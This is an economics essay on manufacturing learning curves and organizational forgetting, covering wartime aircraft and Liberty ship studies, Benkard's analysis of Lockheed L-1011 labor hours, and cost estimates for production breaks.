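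The workers did not become more skilled either. The number of direct workers peaked at about 21,000 in February 1942 and then stayed near 17,000. Many of the experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with whomever it could find. The number of women employed rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944, so the plant did its best work with people who had only a year or two of factory experience.

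The time each airplane spent in the plant did change, falling from about a month and a half in late 1942 to about half a month in 1944. Parts fitted better, which reduced rework in assembly, where workers spent about 80 percent of their hours. Planners also divided the airplane into more subassemblies, so more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. The plant was equipped to build 75 bombers a month, but it delivered 362 in March 1944.

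Mishina compared three measures of experience: months elapsed, cumulative output and the highest monthly output the plant had yet achieved. All three rose while production was expanding. In 1944 Boeing began cutting B-17 production to make room for the larger B-29, so the highest monthly output stopped rising while the other two measures kept growing. Hours per airframe rose from 15,316 in August to 21,357 in December. As with the last Liberty ships, a curve based on cumulative output can't explain this increase, nor can one based on elapsed time.

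All three measures fitted the overall history closely in equations that also allowed for current output and capital per hour of labor. But the equations with elapsed time or cumulative output consistently predicted too few hours whenever hours stopped falling, while the equation with record monthly output did not. When Mishina included both cumulative output and the record rate, the exponent for cumulative output shrank to −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. By the preferred estimates, doubling the record rate cuts hours by 30 percent permanently, and doubling the current rate cuts them by another 17 percent for as long as it lasts. Mishina calls this learning by stretching, because the plant improved when it had to reach a new record rate rather than when it repeated what it could already do. On this account, the fast factory in the thought experiment would finish with lower costs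 than the slow one, even though both had built a thousand machines.

This finding is based on a short period in one plant. The effects of the record rate and cumulative output can be separated only in the nine months after March 1944, when Boeing was also converting the building for the B-29, and Mishina concedes that the resulting confusion could have hidden some learning. Hours also reached their lowest point five months after the record month, so improvement continued after output peaked. Lafond and colleagues, who had data on many plants, report that Mishina's rejection of cumulative output does not generally hold in their records.

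### Aircraft plants under pressure

The government chose its suppliers, so reverse causation is a serious problem even in wartime. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) examines records from 61 American aircraft plants. Production lines with more cumulative output than others in a given month had already been more productive during the preceding year, and their lead did not grow afterwards. Learning by doing should instead produce gains in productivity after the experience. The armed forces seem to have given more orders to plants that were already productive.

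To get around this, Ilzetzki used changes in demand that came from military strategy rather than from how well a particular plant was performing. The armed forces wanted trainers early in the war, bombers in large numbers from 1942, and more transports once the ground campaigns began. They might well have favored the more efficient of two bomber plants, but they did not order bombers instead of trainers because one plant was efficient. Ilzetzki therefore predicted the demand for each line from the output of all the other lines that made the same broad type of aircraft, and examined what happened when that demand rose.

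A 1 percent increase in demand raised a line's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year, relative to other lines. Output per unit of labor and floor space combined rose by a similar amount, so plants were not simply adding equipment. If the same relationship held for a doubling of demand, which is well outside the range of changes the method compares, hours per airplane would fall by about 21 percent. That is close to Wright's figure, but Ilzetzki's estimate is for current demand, not cumulative output.

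Plants that started the war closest to full capacity raised their productivity the most. Output per hour rose 60 percent more in plants that already ran their equipment for long hours than in plants with slack, and output relative to labor and floor space rose twice as much. Ilzetzki argues that a plant with idle shifts can meet new orders by running those shifts, while a plant that is already stretched has to find a better method. The stretched plants subcontracted work, kept absenteeism down and, on more tentative evidence, were quicker to replace near-custom building with production lines. They also differed in other ways, because capacity was not assigned at random. They were older, for instance, but allowing for age did not weaken the result.

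Ilzetzki does not claim that this refutes learning by doing. Current and cumulative output moved so closely together that their effects could barely be separated. When Ilzetzki controlled for current output, extra experience raised productivity only briefly, which could mean that experience matters little or that plants forget quickly. The method also compares each line with the others in the same month, so it leaves out anything that all plants learned at the same time.

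This is in some tension with the finding by Lafond and colleagues that the current rate of production hardly mattered. Timing is one possible reason. They looked mainly at changes from one month to the next, while a plant that gets a surge in orders may need most of a year to reorganize. By then its cumulative output has also grown, and a regression that includes cumulative output would attribute the change to that growth rather than to the pressure of orders that caused it.

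### Research that follows expected sales

Cost reductions that come from research can also be mistaken for effects of experience. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company. They also had detailed records of the company's costs and research, which its staff helped them interpret. Costs followed cumulative output most closely for chemicals on which the company had undertaken specific projects, particularly research to improve the production process. Experience in making the chemicals had generally neither prompted this research nor informed it.

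Sinclair and colleagues explain the link between cost and cumulative output through expected sales. A project that costs $100,000 and saves $1 per kilogram is worth doing for a chemical expected to sell millions of kilograms, but not for one expected to sell 20,000. A chemical that has sold well in the past will usually sell well in the future, so the company directs its research to products with high cumulative output, and their costs fall. Costs therefore do fall as cumulative output rises, but the plant did not have to make all those kilograms to discover the improvement, and a company confident of future sales could have done the research at the start.

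This does not apply directly to airplanes, because chemists can work out a better reaction in a laboratory, whereas many problems in assembling a bomber appear only when workers try to fit the parts together. But research before production matters in other fields too. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee (2014), who showed that technologies can improve significantly before they are sold commercially, when there is hardly any production to learn from. Research can also raise costs. Among the Indian firms that Dosi and colleagues studied in 2017, unit costs in research-intensive industries tended to rise as output accumulated, perhaps because the products were getting better.

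### Forecasting tests of Wright's law against time

If experience were the main cause of falling costs, Wright's law should forecast them better than a rule that ignores output. The usual alternative is a generalized version of Moore's law, which assumes that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Researchers fit each rule to the early part of a technology's history and see how well it predicts the rest. Matt Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, describes tests in which the two rules performed almost equally well in most cases. For solar panels, the two rules' forecasts from around 2015 to 2024 were nearly identical.

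Nagy and colleagues explained the tie in 2013. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), they showed that production had grown roughly exponentially in all the data then available, which makes the two laws equivalent. The tie is therefore another form of the identification problem. It means that decades of successful forecasts with Wright's law are little evidence for learning by doing, though it does not show that experience is unimportant. In tests on about 60 technologies, both laws beat several alternatives, and Baumgärtner and Farmer still regard the choice between them as open.

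Solar power may eventually help to settle whether costs fall with time or with experience, because its growth has to slow down. At present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling at a constant yearly rate, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower growth. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, so the test may not be decisive even then.

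Baumgärtner and Farmer's data on wind power are more informative about the limits of experience. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980. The other costs of a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen on average in almost three decades, even though installed capacity grew enormously. For solar farms the equivalent costs fell by 12 percent a year, as fast as the cost of the panels. They suggest that wind turbines became harder to install as they grew larger, which would have cancelled the gains from learning, while panels stayed about the same size.

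### How much credit experience deserves

A fair estimate is that experience accounts for about half of the fall in cost, if experience means everything that comes with making more of a particular product. The wartime estimates are two-thirds of the fall in labor hours and 40 to 46 percent of the fall in costs and prices, though other assumptions about prewar production could lower the share to about 30 percent. Learning by doing in the strict sense probably accounts for less than half, because the half also includes research, investment and reorganization that large orders paid for or forced on the plants. But some of the fall attributed to time may come from experience that plants picked up from their neighbors. None of these studies isolates what people learned just from making units.

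An even split between experience and time gives a rough answer for the two factories. Suppose the slow factory's costs halve twice over its ten years, a fall of 75 percent, with one halving due to experience and the other to time. The fast factory gets the full halving from experience in its single year, but only a tenth of the progress that comes with time, so its costs fall by about 53 percent. They would fall further if progress elsewhere sped up too, because time here stands for what other people invent, build and learn in the meantime.

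## Organizational forgetting as the decay of a stock

Wright's law treats experience as permanent, but producers may also lose it. This could help explain why hours per unit rose late in the Liberty and B-17 programs. A firm's experience stock is the production experience it still has, and organizational forgetting is the loss of that stock over time. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, lists some ways this could happen: people leave, records go missing, equipment stops working and social networks decay.

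A firm can forget even when none of its workers does. For example, a shipyard loses the know-how to keep a certain seam from cracking when the only welder who has it retires. Workers can also forget without the firm losing much. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article about aircraft production, points out that assembly workers get out of practice during a strike while supervisors and managers stay active on the line, so the company keeps much of its knowledge.

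Staff turnover causes organizational forgetting only if people leave before teaching their replacements what they know, as they often do. David and Brachet, in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011), used data on ambulance companies to separate the effect of turnover from that of individual workers' fading skills, and found that turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting.

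Some forgetting is intentional. In their literature review *Organizational forgetting Part I*, Mariano, Casey and Olivera (2020) distinguish accidental from purposeful forgetting and treat unlearning separately from the depreciation or loss of knowledge. A plant unlearns when it drops an old procedure so that workers will adopt a better one, and its costs should fall as a result.

Workers who switch to a new model may also be slow because their know-how doesn't carry over, even if they remember everything about the old one. This failure of spillover differs from forgetting, which, as the term is used here, continues month after month even if the product never changes.

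### The retention equation

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple gave forgetting its standard mathematical form in 1990, in a study of the Liberty shipyards:

K(t) = λ · K(t−1) + q(t)

*K(t)* is the experience stock in month *t*, *q(t)* is that month's output, and *λ* is the retention rate, the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. Hours per unit depend on the stock in the same way as they depend on cumulative output in the ordinary learning curve. If *λ* is 1, nothing decays and the stock equals cumulative output, so the ordinary curve is a special case.

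Suppose a plant loses 5 percent of its stock of experience each month, so λ is 0.95. A machine it built a year ago then adds 0.95^12, or 54 percent, as much to the present stock as one it built this month. A machine from five years ago adds 5 percent as much. The half-life, the time in which half of the experience disappears, is 13.5 months, the value of *n* for which 0.95^n equals 0.5.

If output is constant, the stock now has a ceiling. Each month the plant gains *q* and loses 5 percent of what it had, so the loss grows with the stock. Gain and loss balance when 0.05 · K = q, so the stock can't exceed 20 months' output. In general the ceiling is q/(1 − λ). The table shows the results for a plant that makes 100 machines a month on an 80 percent curve and needs 100,000 hours for the first machine.

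| Time since start | Cumulative output | Experience stock | Hours per machine, no forgetting | Hours per machine, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,200 | 919 | 10,200 | 11,100 |
| 2 years | 2,400 | 1,416 | 8,200 | 9,700 |
| 5 years | 6,000 | 1,908 | 6,100 | 8,800 |
| 10 years | 12,000 | 1,996 | 4,900 | 8,700 |

Forgetting hardly matters in the first year, when there is little old experience to lose. Over the second five years, it cancels nearly all further improvement. The plant is then relearning each month about as much as it loses, so an engineer who saw only the hours might wrongly conclude that the process had reached its technical limit.

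If the plant cuts output to 50 machines a month, the ceiling on its stock falls from 2,000 to 1,000, and the stock begins to shrink towards the new level. Hours per machine are 9 percent higher after a year, 15 percent higher after two years and eventually 25 percent higher, which reverses the gain from one doubling. Forgetting can thus raise hours per machine even while cumulative output grows, which the plain learning curve rules out.

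Forgetting at 5 percent a month can't produce a sharp rise in hours per unit. Boeing's hours per B-17 rose by 39 percent between August and December 1944. On an 80 percent curve, that would take the loss of 64 percent of the experience stock in four months. Even if the plant had delivered nothing, the stock would have had to decay by 23 percent a month. The plant was still delivering bombers, which added to the stock, so the true rate would have to be higher. The conversion of the building for the B-29 is a more likely cause of most of the rise.

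Forgetting also changes what a sale is worth to a firm. *Learning by doing, organizational forgetting, and industry dynamics*, by Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, models competition between firms that both learn and forget. It finds that the combination can lead to aggressive pricing, so forgetting does not simply cancel learning. Firms have a reason to price low because the winner of an order replenishes its experience while the rival that misses it loses some of its own, which can do the rival lasting harm.

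### Forgetting when output grows

Few industries that are learning quickly have constant output. For a growing producer it is easier to treat time as continuous. Let output *q* grow at a rate *g*, and let experience decay at a rate *d*. The stock *E* then changes according to

dE/dt = q − d · E

Suppose that the stock eventually grows at the same rate as output. Then dE/dt equals g · E, and the equation becomes g · E = q − d · E, which gives

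E = q / (g + d)

If the plant starts with more or less experience than this, the difference decays at the rate *d*, so the stock always tends towards this path. The formula reduces to the ceiling for constant output when *g* is zero, and to q/g, the value that cumulative output approaches, when *d* is zero.

The ratio of these two stocks, (g + d)/g, doesn't depend on time. A growing producer that forgets therefore has a constant fraction of the experience it would otherwise have, and its hours per unit are higher by a constant percentage. Those hours still fall at the same yearly rate as they would without forgetting. When output is flat, forgetting stops the decline in hours.

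The distance depends on the growth rate. A loss of 5 percent a month is a decay rate *d* of about 0.62 a year, which gives the following results on an 80 percent curve.

| Yearly growth of output | Extra hours per unit due to forgetting | Delay compared with no forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 21 years |
| 40% | 40% | 3.1 years |
| 100% | 23% | 11 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 8% | 5 weeks |

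The last column shows how long after the other producer the forgetful one reaches any given number of hours. The first row shows that a fixed percentage can be large. At 10 percent growth, most of the plant's past output is too old to add much to its current experience. If a producer grows tenfold in a year, nearly all its experience is recent and has had little time to decay.

This result makes forgetting hard to measure. If output grows at a constant rate, the experience stock is always the same fraction of cumulative output, so the two explain costs equally well. A firm that forgets half its experience every year would leave records of the same shape as one that forgets nothing. To tell them apart, researchers need periods when growth changed, preferably when output fell.

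### How fast do producers forget?

To estimate the retention rate, a researcher computes the experience stock for different values of λ and picks the value that best accounts for productivity. The learning rate has to be re-estimated for each value. Suppose hours per unit halve while cumulative output grows eightfold, which is three doublings. Without forgetting, the learning rate is 21 percent. If forgetting has limited the growth of the experience stock to fourfold, hours halved over only two doublings, and the learning rate is 29 percent. Researchers who allow for forgetting therefore tend to find both that producers lose experience and that they learn more from each unit.

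Argote, Beckman and Epple's main estimate was that the Liberty yards lost about 25 percent of their experience each month, with an interval of roughly 15 to 35 percent. At that rate, experience has a half-life of 2.4 months, and a yard with constant output can never have more than four months' worth of it. The yard reaches 90 percent of that limit in eight months. After a year without production, it would have 3 percent of its experience left.

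In 2007 Thompson used archival data on the same program and reported rates of forgetting that were "much smaller than previously reported, and may well be zero". The archival records let Thompson control for changes in the mix of ships, try other forms of the learning curve and examine the link with labor turnover. The most famous case of rapid forgetting therefore depends heavily on the data and the controls, although Thompson's result does not establish that the yards forgot nothing.

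Popular accounts of these two papers give different numbers. A 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the 1990 estimate at 15 to 25 percent a month, which covers only the lower half of the original interval. It puts Thompson's at 3 to 6 percent, which leaves out the possibility of zero. Hidalgo adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year at Thompson's rates. That is right for 6 percent, but at 3 percent it would take almost two years.

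Researchers have also found forgetting in service businesses. Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania belonging to ten franchisees of the same corporation. In weekly data covering a year and a half, the cost of a pizza fell significantly as stores gained experience, but the knowledge depreciated rapidly. This is evidence that some organizations can forget quickly, but it is a poor guide to the rate in a shipyard or an aircraft plant, where the work, equipment and written records are very different.

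In *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (2013), Egelman, Epple and colleagues found the opposite in a modern factory. Two of the four researchers, Argote and Epple, had also worked on the shipyard study. The team applied the 1990 equation to ten years of weekly records from an American-owned plant that makes high-technology hardware components in a developing country. They estimated a weekly retention rate of 1.001, with a standard error of 0.002, which means no forgetting. A loss of 5 percent a month would be a weekly retention rate of 0.988, more than six standard errors below the estimate. Adding a time trend did not change the result.

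That estimate is precise, but it covers one factory. Demand for the factory's products grew over the decade and it hired workers as it needed them, so its know-how was in constant use. A plant that lays people off might retain less of its know-how.

Egelman and colleagues cite six earlier studies that found significant depreciation, including the one on pizza stores, and two that found little or none, including Thompson's. This count doesn't settle much, because the studies cover very different organizations and some could not rule out other effects that resemble forgetting. For a factory that keeps producing the same product, depreciation of 25 percent a month looks much too high, and a rate of a few percent or less fits the better data. Even a few percent would matter to a plant with flat output, as the illustration at 5 percent shows.

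### What else can look like forgetting

A small rise in cost implies a large loss of experience because the learning curve is flat after many units. On an 80 percent curve, a 1 percent rise in hours corresponds to a 3 percent fall in the stock of experience. Any unmeasured change that makes work slightly harder can therefore be mistaken for serious forgetting.

Changes in the product mix can look like forgetting. If a plant that forgets nothing replaces half its standard machines with custom versions that take 25 percent more labor, its average hours per machine rise by 12.5 percent. An analyst who counts every machine alike would conclude that the plant had lost 31 percent of its experience. A changing mix may also confuse workers. Egelman and colleagues note that workers sometimes apply what they learned on one product to another where it doesn't fit, and that this too can appear in the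 data as incomplete retention.

Such details mattered in the factory they studied. Over the decade it made 1,139 versions of its main products and 5,818 versions of its other products, mostly to suit particular buyers. For the main products, a 1 percent increase in versions per unit shipped reduced output by 0.2 percent with the same labor and experience. Learning appeared to slow down as experience accumulated, but the slowdown disappeared once the researchers allowed for this effect. Without records of the versions, an analyst could have misjudged the learning rate in this way, or made a similar mistake about the retention rate.

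Unmeasured capital can be mistaken for forgetting. Calship added equipment after its first ships. If an analyst has no data on that equipment, the yard will seem to have learned very little from building those ships, since hours per ship were still high afterward. Recent output predicts productivity better because it comes from the period with the new equipment. A model that discounts old output will therefore fit better than one that doesn't, and the analyst will interpret the discount as forgetting, even though the yard had only acquired better equipment.

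A similar problem arises when good and bad months come in runs. If the experience stock loses 25 percent a month, it is little more than an average of the last few months' output. Recent output helps predict current output for many reasons unrelated to memory, such as a steady supply of steel or a good manager. Very fast forgetting is also hard to distinguish from an effect of the current production rate.

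Some methods, such as the cumulative average version of the learning curve, have the opposite fault and hide forgetting. If machines have averaged 12,000 hours so far and the latest takes 9,000, the average falls even though the one before took only 8,500. *Learning assessment and depreciation in learning*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports that this version shows a statistically significant learning effect even in randomly generated data. It also identifies potential problems with the 1990 depreciation model and proposes a different one.

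Disruptions can also raise costs, and they often come when output is changing. Clement describes a study of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 airliner by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed the plane's costs as company economists in the 1980s. The three economists' model includes parts shortages, strikes and the number of existing aircraft grounded for maintenance, since airlines sometimes demand parts from unfinished planes for repairs. With these factors, the model closely matches actual costs, including a period when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. They conclude that forgetting is real but much less important than earlier work suggested. Benkard, by contrast, found support for forgetting in the production of another airliner, the Lockheed L-1011.

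Forgetting can itself cause parts shortages, though. A supplier that dismissed its experienced machinists in a slump may deliver late when orders return. The airplane maker's records will then show a parts shortage, even if the underlying cause is forgetting at the supplier.

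## The Lockheed L-1011, whose costs rose late in production

To measure forgetting, researchers need a producer whose output fell and then recovered while the product and the plant stayed much the same. Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, nearly meets these conditions. Lockheed built 250 of the planes in California between 1970 and 1984, competing with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Demand for airliners was so unstable that yearly output ranged from 4 planes to 42. In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist Lanier Benkard (2000) used Lockheed's own records to study how well the company retained its production experience.

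Lockheed gave Benkard the direct labor hours spent on each plane for making parts, assembling the plane and testing it in flight. The records for the last 12 planes were incomplete, which left 238 planes. The hours exclude work on the wing, the tail, the doors and other large sections, which Lockheed subcontracted, mainly to its sister company in Georgia.

At first, the hours per plane fell much as Wright's law would predict. Plane 112, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first plane. Then hours began to rise, reaching a second peak with plane 181, completed in March 1980. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2000) estimates that the first ten planes cost about $220 million each in 1994 dollars, excluding fixed costs. That was about three times the average for 1979, the year before the second peak.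 For much of the program, Lockheed spent more on building a plane than it received for it, and it eventually lost several billion dollars.

### How the plain learning curve fails

Benkard first fitted an ordinary learning curve, based on cumulative output, to the first 112 planes. The fit was close, with predicted hours typically differing from actual hours by about 11 percent. The learning rate was 30 percent, above the aircraft industry's usual 20 percent. Data from those planes alone would not have suggested forgetting. Extended to plane 181, the same curve predicts 22 percent fewer hours than for plane 112, but actual hours rose.

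When Benkard fitted the curve to all 238 planes, the learning rate dropped to 18 percent and the typical error grew to about 25 percent. Such a curve can't turn upward, so it could only slope more gently. This made it fit the early planes worse and still left the later increase unexplained.

Benkard then replaced cumulative output with an experience stock that decays each month, as in the shipyard study by Argote, Beckman and Epple. This adds one parameter, the retention rate. Benkard reports that the change cut the unexplained variation, measured as the sum of squared errors in the logarithm of hours, from 12.9 to 2.9. The study's tables give different starting values, 15.0 for the plain curve and 11.0 for a curve that also allows for the production rate, but the reduction is at least 74 percent from any of them. The typical error was again about 11 percent, this time over the whole run.

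Benkard guarded against reverse causation by using instruments that shifted demand or costs but Lockheed could not influence, such as world economic output and the prices of oil and aluminum. He included oil prices from up to four years earlier because the more fuel-efficient version of the plane arrived well after the oil shock that made airlines want it.

### What a loss of 4 percent a month does

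In the preferred estimate, Lockheed retained 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. At that rate, about 61 percent of the experience remains after a year and half remains after 17 months. The loss of 4 percent a month is far slower than the 25 percent that the shipyard study reported, but fast enough to matter in a slump.

Suppose Lockheed's stock of experience is equivalent to 60 newly built planes when orders collapse and output falls to 4 a year. The stock falls to 40 planes after one year and 28 after two. By Benkard's estimate of how hours depend on experience, hours per plane rise by 29 percent in the first year and by 63 percent over both years, even though the company has built eight more planes.

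Forgetting can also keep hours rising after orders return. A stock of experience worth 40 planes loses the equivalent of 1.6 planes a month, or about 19 a year. If output recovers from 10 planes a year to 15, the company still loses experience faster than it gains it.

The estimated learning rate was 35 to 40 percent. This is higher than the rate on the plain curve because it measures the fall in hours for each doubling of retained experience, which at constant output can never exceed 25 months' production.

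### Two models on the same line

Lockheed made the L-1011 in four versions. Three shared a fuselage and differed mainly in engines, fuel tanks and landing gear. The fourth, the L-1011-500, had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold and galley. Lockheed introduced it in 1978, and it made up a fifth of all L-1011s.

Benkard wanted to know how much of the experience with one type helped with the other, and gave each its own stock:

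K₁(t) = λ · K₁(t−1) + q₁(t−1) + s · q₅₀₀(t−1)

K₅₀₀(t) = λ · K₅₀₀(t−1) + q₅₀₀(t−1) + s · q₁(t−1)

*K₁* is the experience stock for the standard planes and *K₅₀₀* is the stock for the short ones. *q* is the output of each type in the previous month, and *λ* is the retention rate. The new parameter *s* measures spillover between the two types. If *s* is 1, building a plane of either type adds equally to both stocks, and if it is 0, experience with one type does not carry over to the other.

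The spillover estimate was 0.70. Benkard interprets this as the share of production tasks that the two types had in common, a surprisingly low share for versions of one airliner that the same workers built in the same plants. The estimate implies that the first short plane took 25 percent more labor than another standard one would have. If Lockheed had kept making the two types in equal numbers, each would have needed about 11 percent more labor than a single type at the same total output. Benkard regards 70 percent as an upper limit on spillover between two entirely different aircraft. The spillover estimate is the least stable of the estimates, rising as high as 0.79 when Benkard added other variables.

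Benkard also used the estimates to calculate how much labor other production schedules would have required. With forgetting, faster production takes less labor per plane, because less experience decays before the company can use it. If Lockheed had made only one type at a steady 20 planes a year, the average plane would have taken 374,000 hours. At 40 a year it would have taken 325,000, or 13 percent less.

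Uneven output barely changed the average labor needed per plane. Lockheed's planes averaged 382,000 labor hours each, and the same mix of types built at a steady 20 a year would have averaged 385,000. The rush of orders in the early years saved slightly more hours on the planes built then than the slump added to the later ones.

### Other explanations for the rise

Benkard tested several possible reasons for the increase in hours besides forgetting. The table compares how well the equations fit. A lower figure in the last column is only a rough sign of a closer fit, because adding a variable can make the figure worse when the equation is estimated with instruments.

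| What the equation includes | Learning rate | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output only | 18% | 15.0 |
| Also the production rate | 21% | 11.0 |
| Also the production rate and calendar time | 53% | 5.4 |
| Also the production rate and changes in it | 19% | 15.8 |
| Also the production rate and a fixed cost of making two types | 29% | 2.4 |
| Forgetting, with complete spillover | 36% | 2.9 |
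| Forgetting, with incomplete spillover | 36% | 2.3 |

The machinists' union was on strike for the last three months of 1977, near the start of the main increase. But production was already very low in that recession, so the strike hardly affected the schedule. Hours also peaked more than two years later. Benkard tried several ways of including the strike in the equations, and none helped.

Labor hoarding does not seem to explain the rise in Lockheed's costs, because hours per plane and output reached their second peaks together. When a company keeps idle workers through a slump, their hours are spread over fewer planes, so hours per plane should be highest when output is lowest.

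That timing is also evidence against economies of scale. Hours fell as output rose in the first half of the run, but the two rose together in the second half. No stable relationship between the production rate and hours can produce both patterns. Once Benkard allowed for forgetting, the production rate added very little to the explanation.

Newspapers reported that Lockheed had great difficulty increasing production after 1978, so the expansion itself might have raised costs. Benkard found weak evidence that increases in the production rate raised labor hours and that decreases lowered them. These effects explained little of the rise in hours, and they disappeared when the equations included forgetting.

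Adding calendar time improved the fit a good deal, but only by implying that Lockheed's technology got steadily worse, so Benkard rejected the equation. Forgetting would also produce roughly this upward drift in hours if the equation had no other way to represent it.

The hardest alternative explanation to dismiss is that making two types at once took extra labor. An equation with no forgetting, but with a fixed increase in hours from the introduction of the shorter L-1011-500 onward, fits slightly better than one with forgetting and complete spillover. Benkard objects that hours began to rise before the shorter plane arrived and peaked well after. A fixed increase also can't explain why the shorter planes took more and more labor for about two years, when the number of types had not changed and output was growing.

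This is a good argument, but the statistics add little support. When Benkard put forgetting, spillover and the fixed cost into one equation, the estimated fixed cost was close to zero, but its standard error was so large that even a doubling of hours would have been consistent with the data. The L-1011-500 arrived just when forgetting would have been raising costs, and one production run contains only one such episode.

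Changes in capital complicate the analysis less here than at Calship. Lockheed used the same plants throughout and, like other aircraft makers, avoided changing its production process once work was underway. Executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set production back because they disrupted workers' routines. However, Lockheed went down to a single production line in the later years, and the equations have no separate term for that.

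### The seniority rule

The hours show that Lockheed became less efficient, but not how it lost its experience. Benkard suspects the cause was a rule in the machinists' contract that gave workers "displacement rights", also called bumping rights.

When a job became vacant, Lockheed had to fill it with an existing employee if it could, even one who needed retraining. That employee's old job then had to be filled the same way, so one opening could lead as many as ten workers to change jobs. In a layoff, a senior worker whose job disappeared could take the job of someone more junior, who could in turn displace someone else.

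A company under this rule can lose far more know-how than it would from departures alone, because many of the workers who stay move to unfamiliar jobs. Benkard expected the worst effects when employment grew again, because Lockheed then had to train new workers and retrain existing ones at the same time. Lockheed often could not rehire the people it had laid off, and new workers in the industry can take a year or two to become fully productive. Individual forgetting may also have contributed, since a crew could spend four weeks on one assembly and so rarely repeated each task.

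Lockheed's managers evidently thought the rule was expensive. They told Benkard that management had brought about the 1977 strike to try to get rid of it, but the union won and the rule stayed in place.

Benkard couldn't test this explanation directly because the study had no data on turnover or on who did which job. If layoffs and bumping caused most of the loss, experience should have disappeared faster when output was changing quickly, but the data didn't support a retention rate that varied with either output or changes in output. A constant loss of 4 percent a month looks more like ordinary turnover or fading skills, although monthly output may be too crude a measure of employment to tell.

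Benkard also inferred experience from output. He dated each plane by its first flight and counted all the experience from building it at that point, although a plane took 7 to 15 months to build. This is probably why the equations fit the first ten planes worst. If subcontracted sections such as wings or doors arrived late or fitted badly, workers in California would have spent extra hours on them, and the equations would have wrongly attributed those hours to lost experience.

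### The later reanalysis

Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, whose work on the MD-80 airliner also bears on forgetting, reexamined the case of the L-1011 about a decade later. According to Clement, they first looked at costs in the months around strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. The economists concluded that this pattern was hard to reconcile with the large amount of forgetting Benkard had found.

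At Benkard's retention rate, three months without production would destroy about 12 percent of the experience stock and raise hours by about 8 percent, so a small increase after a strike is consistent with Benkard's estimate. The quick recovery is harder to reconcile with it, since the effect should take more than a year to shrink by half. But strikers normally return to their old jobs, so a strike doesn't reproduce what happens when a company lays people off, reassigns the rest and hires new workers two years later.

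In their second and more important test, they estimated a model of L-1011 production that included strikes and parts shortages, and the role of forgetting became much smaller. Lockheed's data on shortages were not available, so they used a proxy, and the result depends on how accurate that proxy is. Still, a company trying to expand quickly after a slump is likely to face shortages, and Benkard's equations did not include them.

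Benkard's estimate of 4 percent a month is therefore more likely too high than too low. It had already fallen from 4.8 percent when Benkard allowed for one other cause of the late rise in hours, incomplete spillover to the L-1011-500.

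## What it costs to stop a production line and restart it

Lockheed still built four L-1011s in the worst year of its slump, but other producers have stopped completely and restarted months or years later. Cost analysts call the gap a production break. The relearning penalty is the extra hours or cost per unit after the break, compared with unbroken production.

A break also has costs that have little to do with the learning curve. The producer has to store its tooling, set it up again, and hire and train workers. *How Green Was My Labor* (Johnstone, 2021) cites industry estimates that a shipyard takes three to five years to fully train a new hire as a tradesman. The producer also has to requalify suppliers by testing their parts and processes again, and find substitutes for parts that are no longer made. These are mostly one-time costs, so they add less to each unit if the producer builds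 many. The relearning penalty applies to every unit, though it is largest for the first few.

American ammunition plants routinely stop and restart small lines. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993) reproduces a list of the usual problems that the Army gave RAND, an American research organization, in 1992. Idle machines tended to break down even when the plant had maintained them. Technical drawings could be wrong because plants had made some changes under waivers that nobody recorded. The Army could find no one who had ever run the line for 16-inch naval shells, which were last made in the 1950s.

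### The Anderlohr method

The standard way to estimate how much learning a break destroys comes from a 1969 article by George Anderlohr, according to *A Closed-Form Solution for the Production-Break Retrograde Method* (2011). An analyst scores the loss in five categories and gives each a weight. The weighted average is the share of learning lost. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* gives these scores for a six-month break:

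| Category | Weight | Share lost | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers | 30% | 51% | 15.30% |
| Supervisors | 20% | 19% | 3.80% |
| Continuity of the line | 20% | 50% | 10.00% |
| Tooling | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Methods | 15% | 7% | 1.05% |
| Total | 100% | | 30.9% |

Continuity covers the physical layout of the line, which a plant may have to change or adapt for new workers.

Suppose the plant from the earlier examples, which has an 80 percent curve, stops for six months after its hundredth airplane. The first airplane took 100,000 hours and the hundredth took 22,700, so the plant has learned to save 77,300 hours per airplane. Under this method, it loses 30.9 percent of that saving during the break, or 23,900 hours. The next airplane therefore takes 46,500 hours instead of 22,600. That is about as long as the 11th airplane took, so the analyst assumes the plant follows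 its old curve again from that point. Its next 100 airplanes take 2.86 million hours instead of 2.01 million, a relearning penalty of 42 percent.

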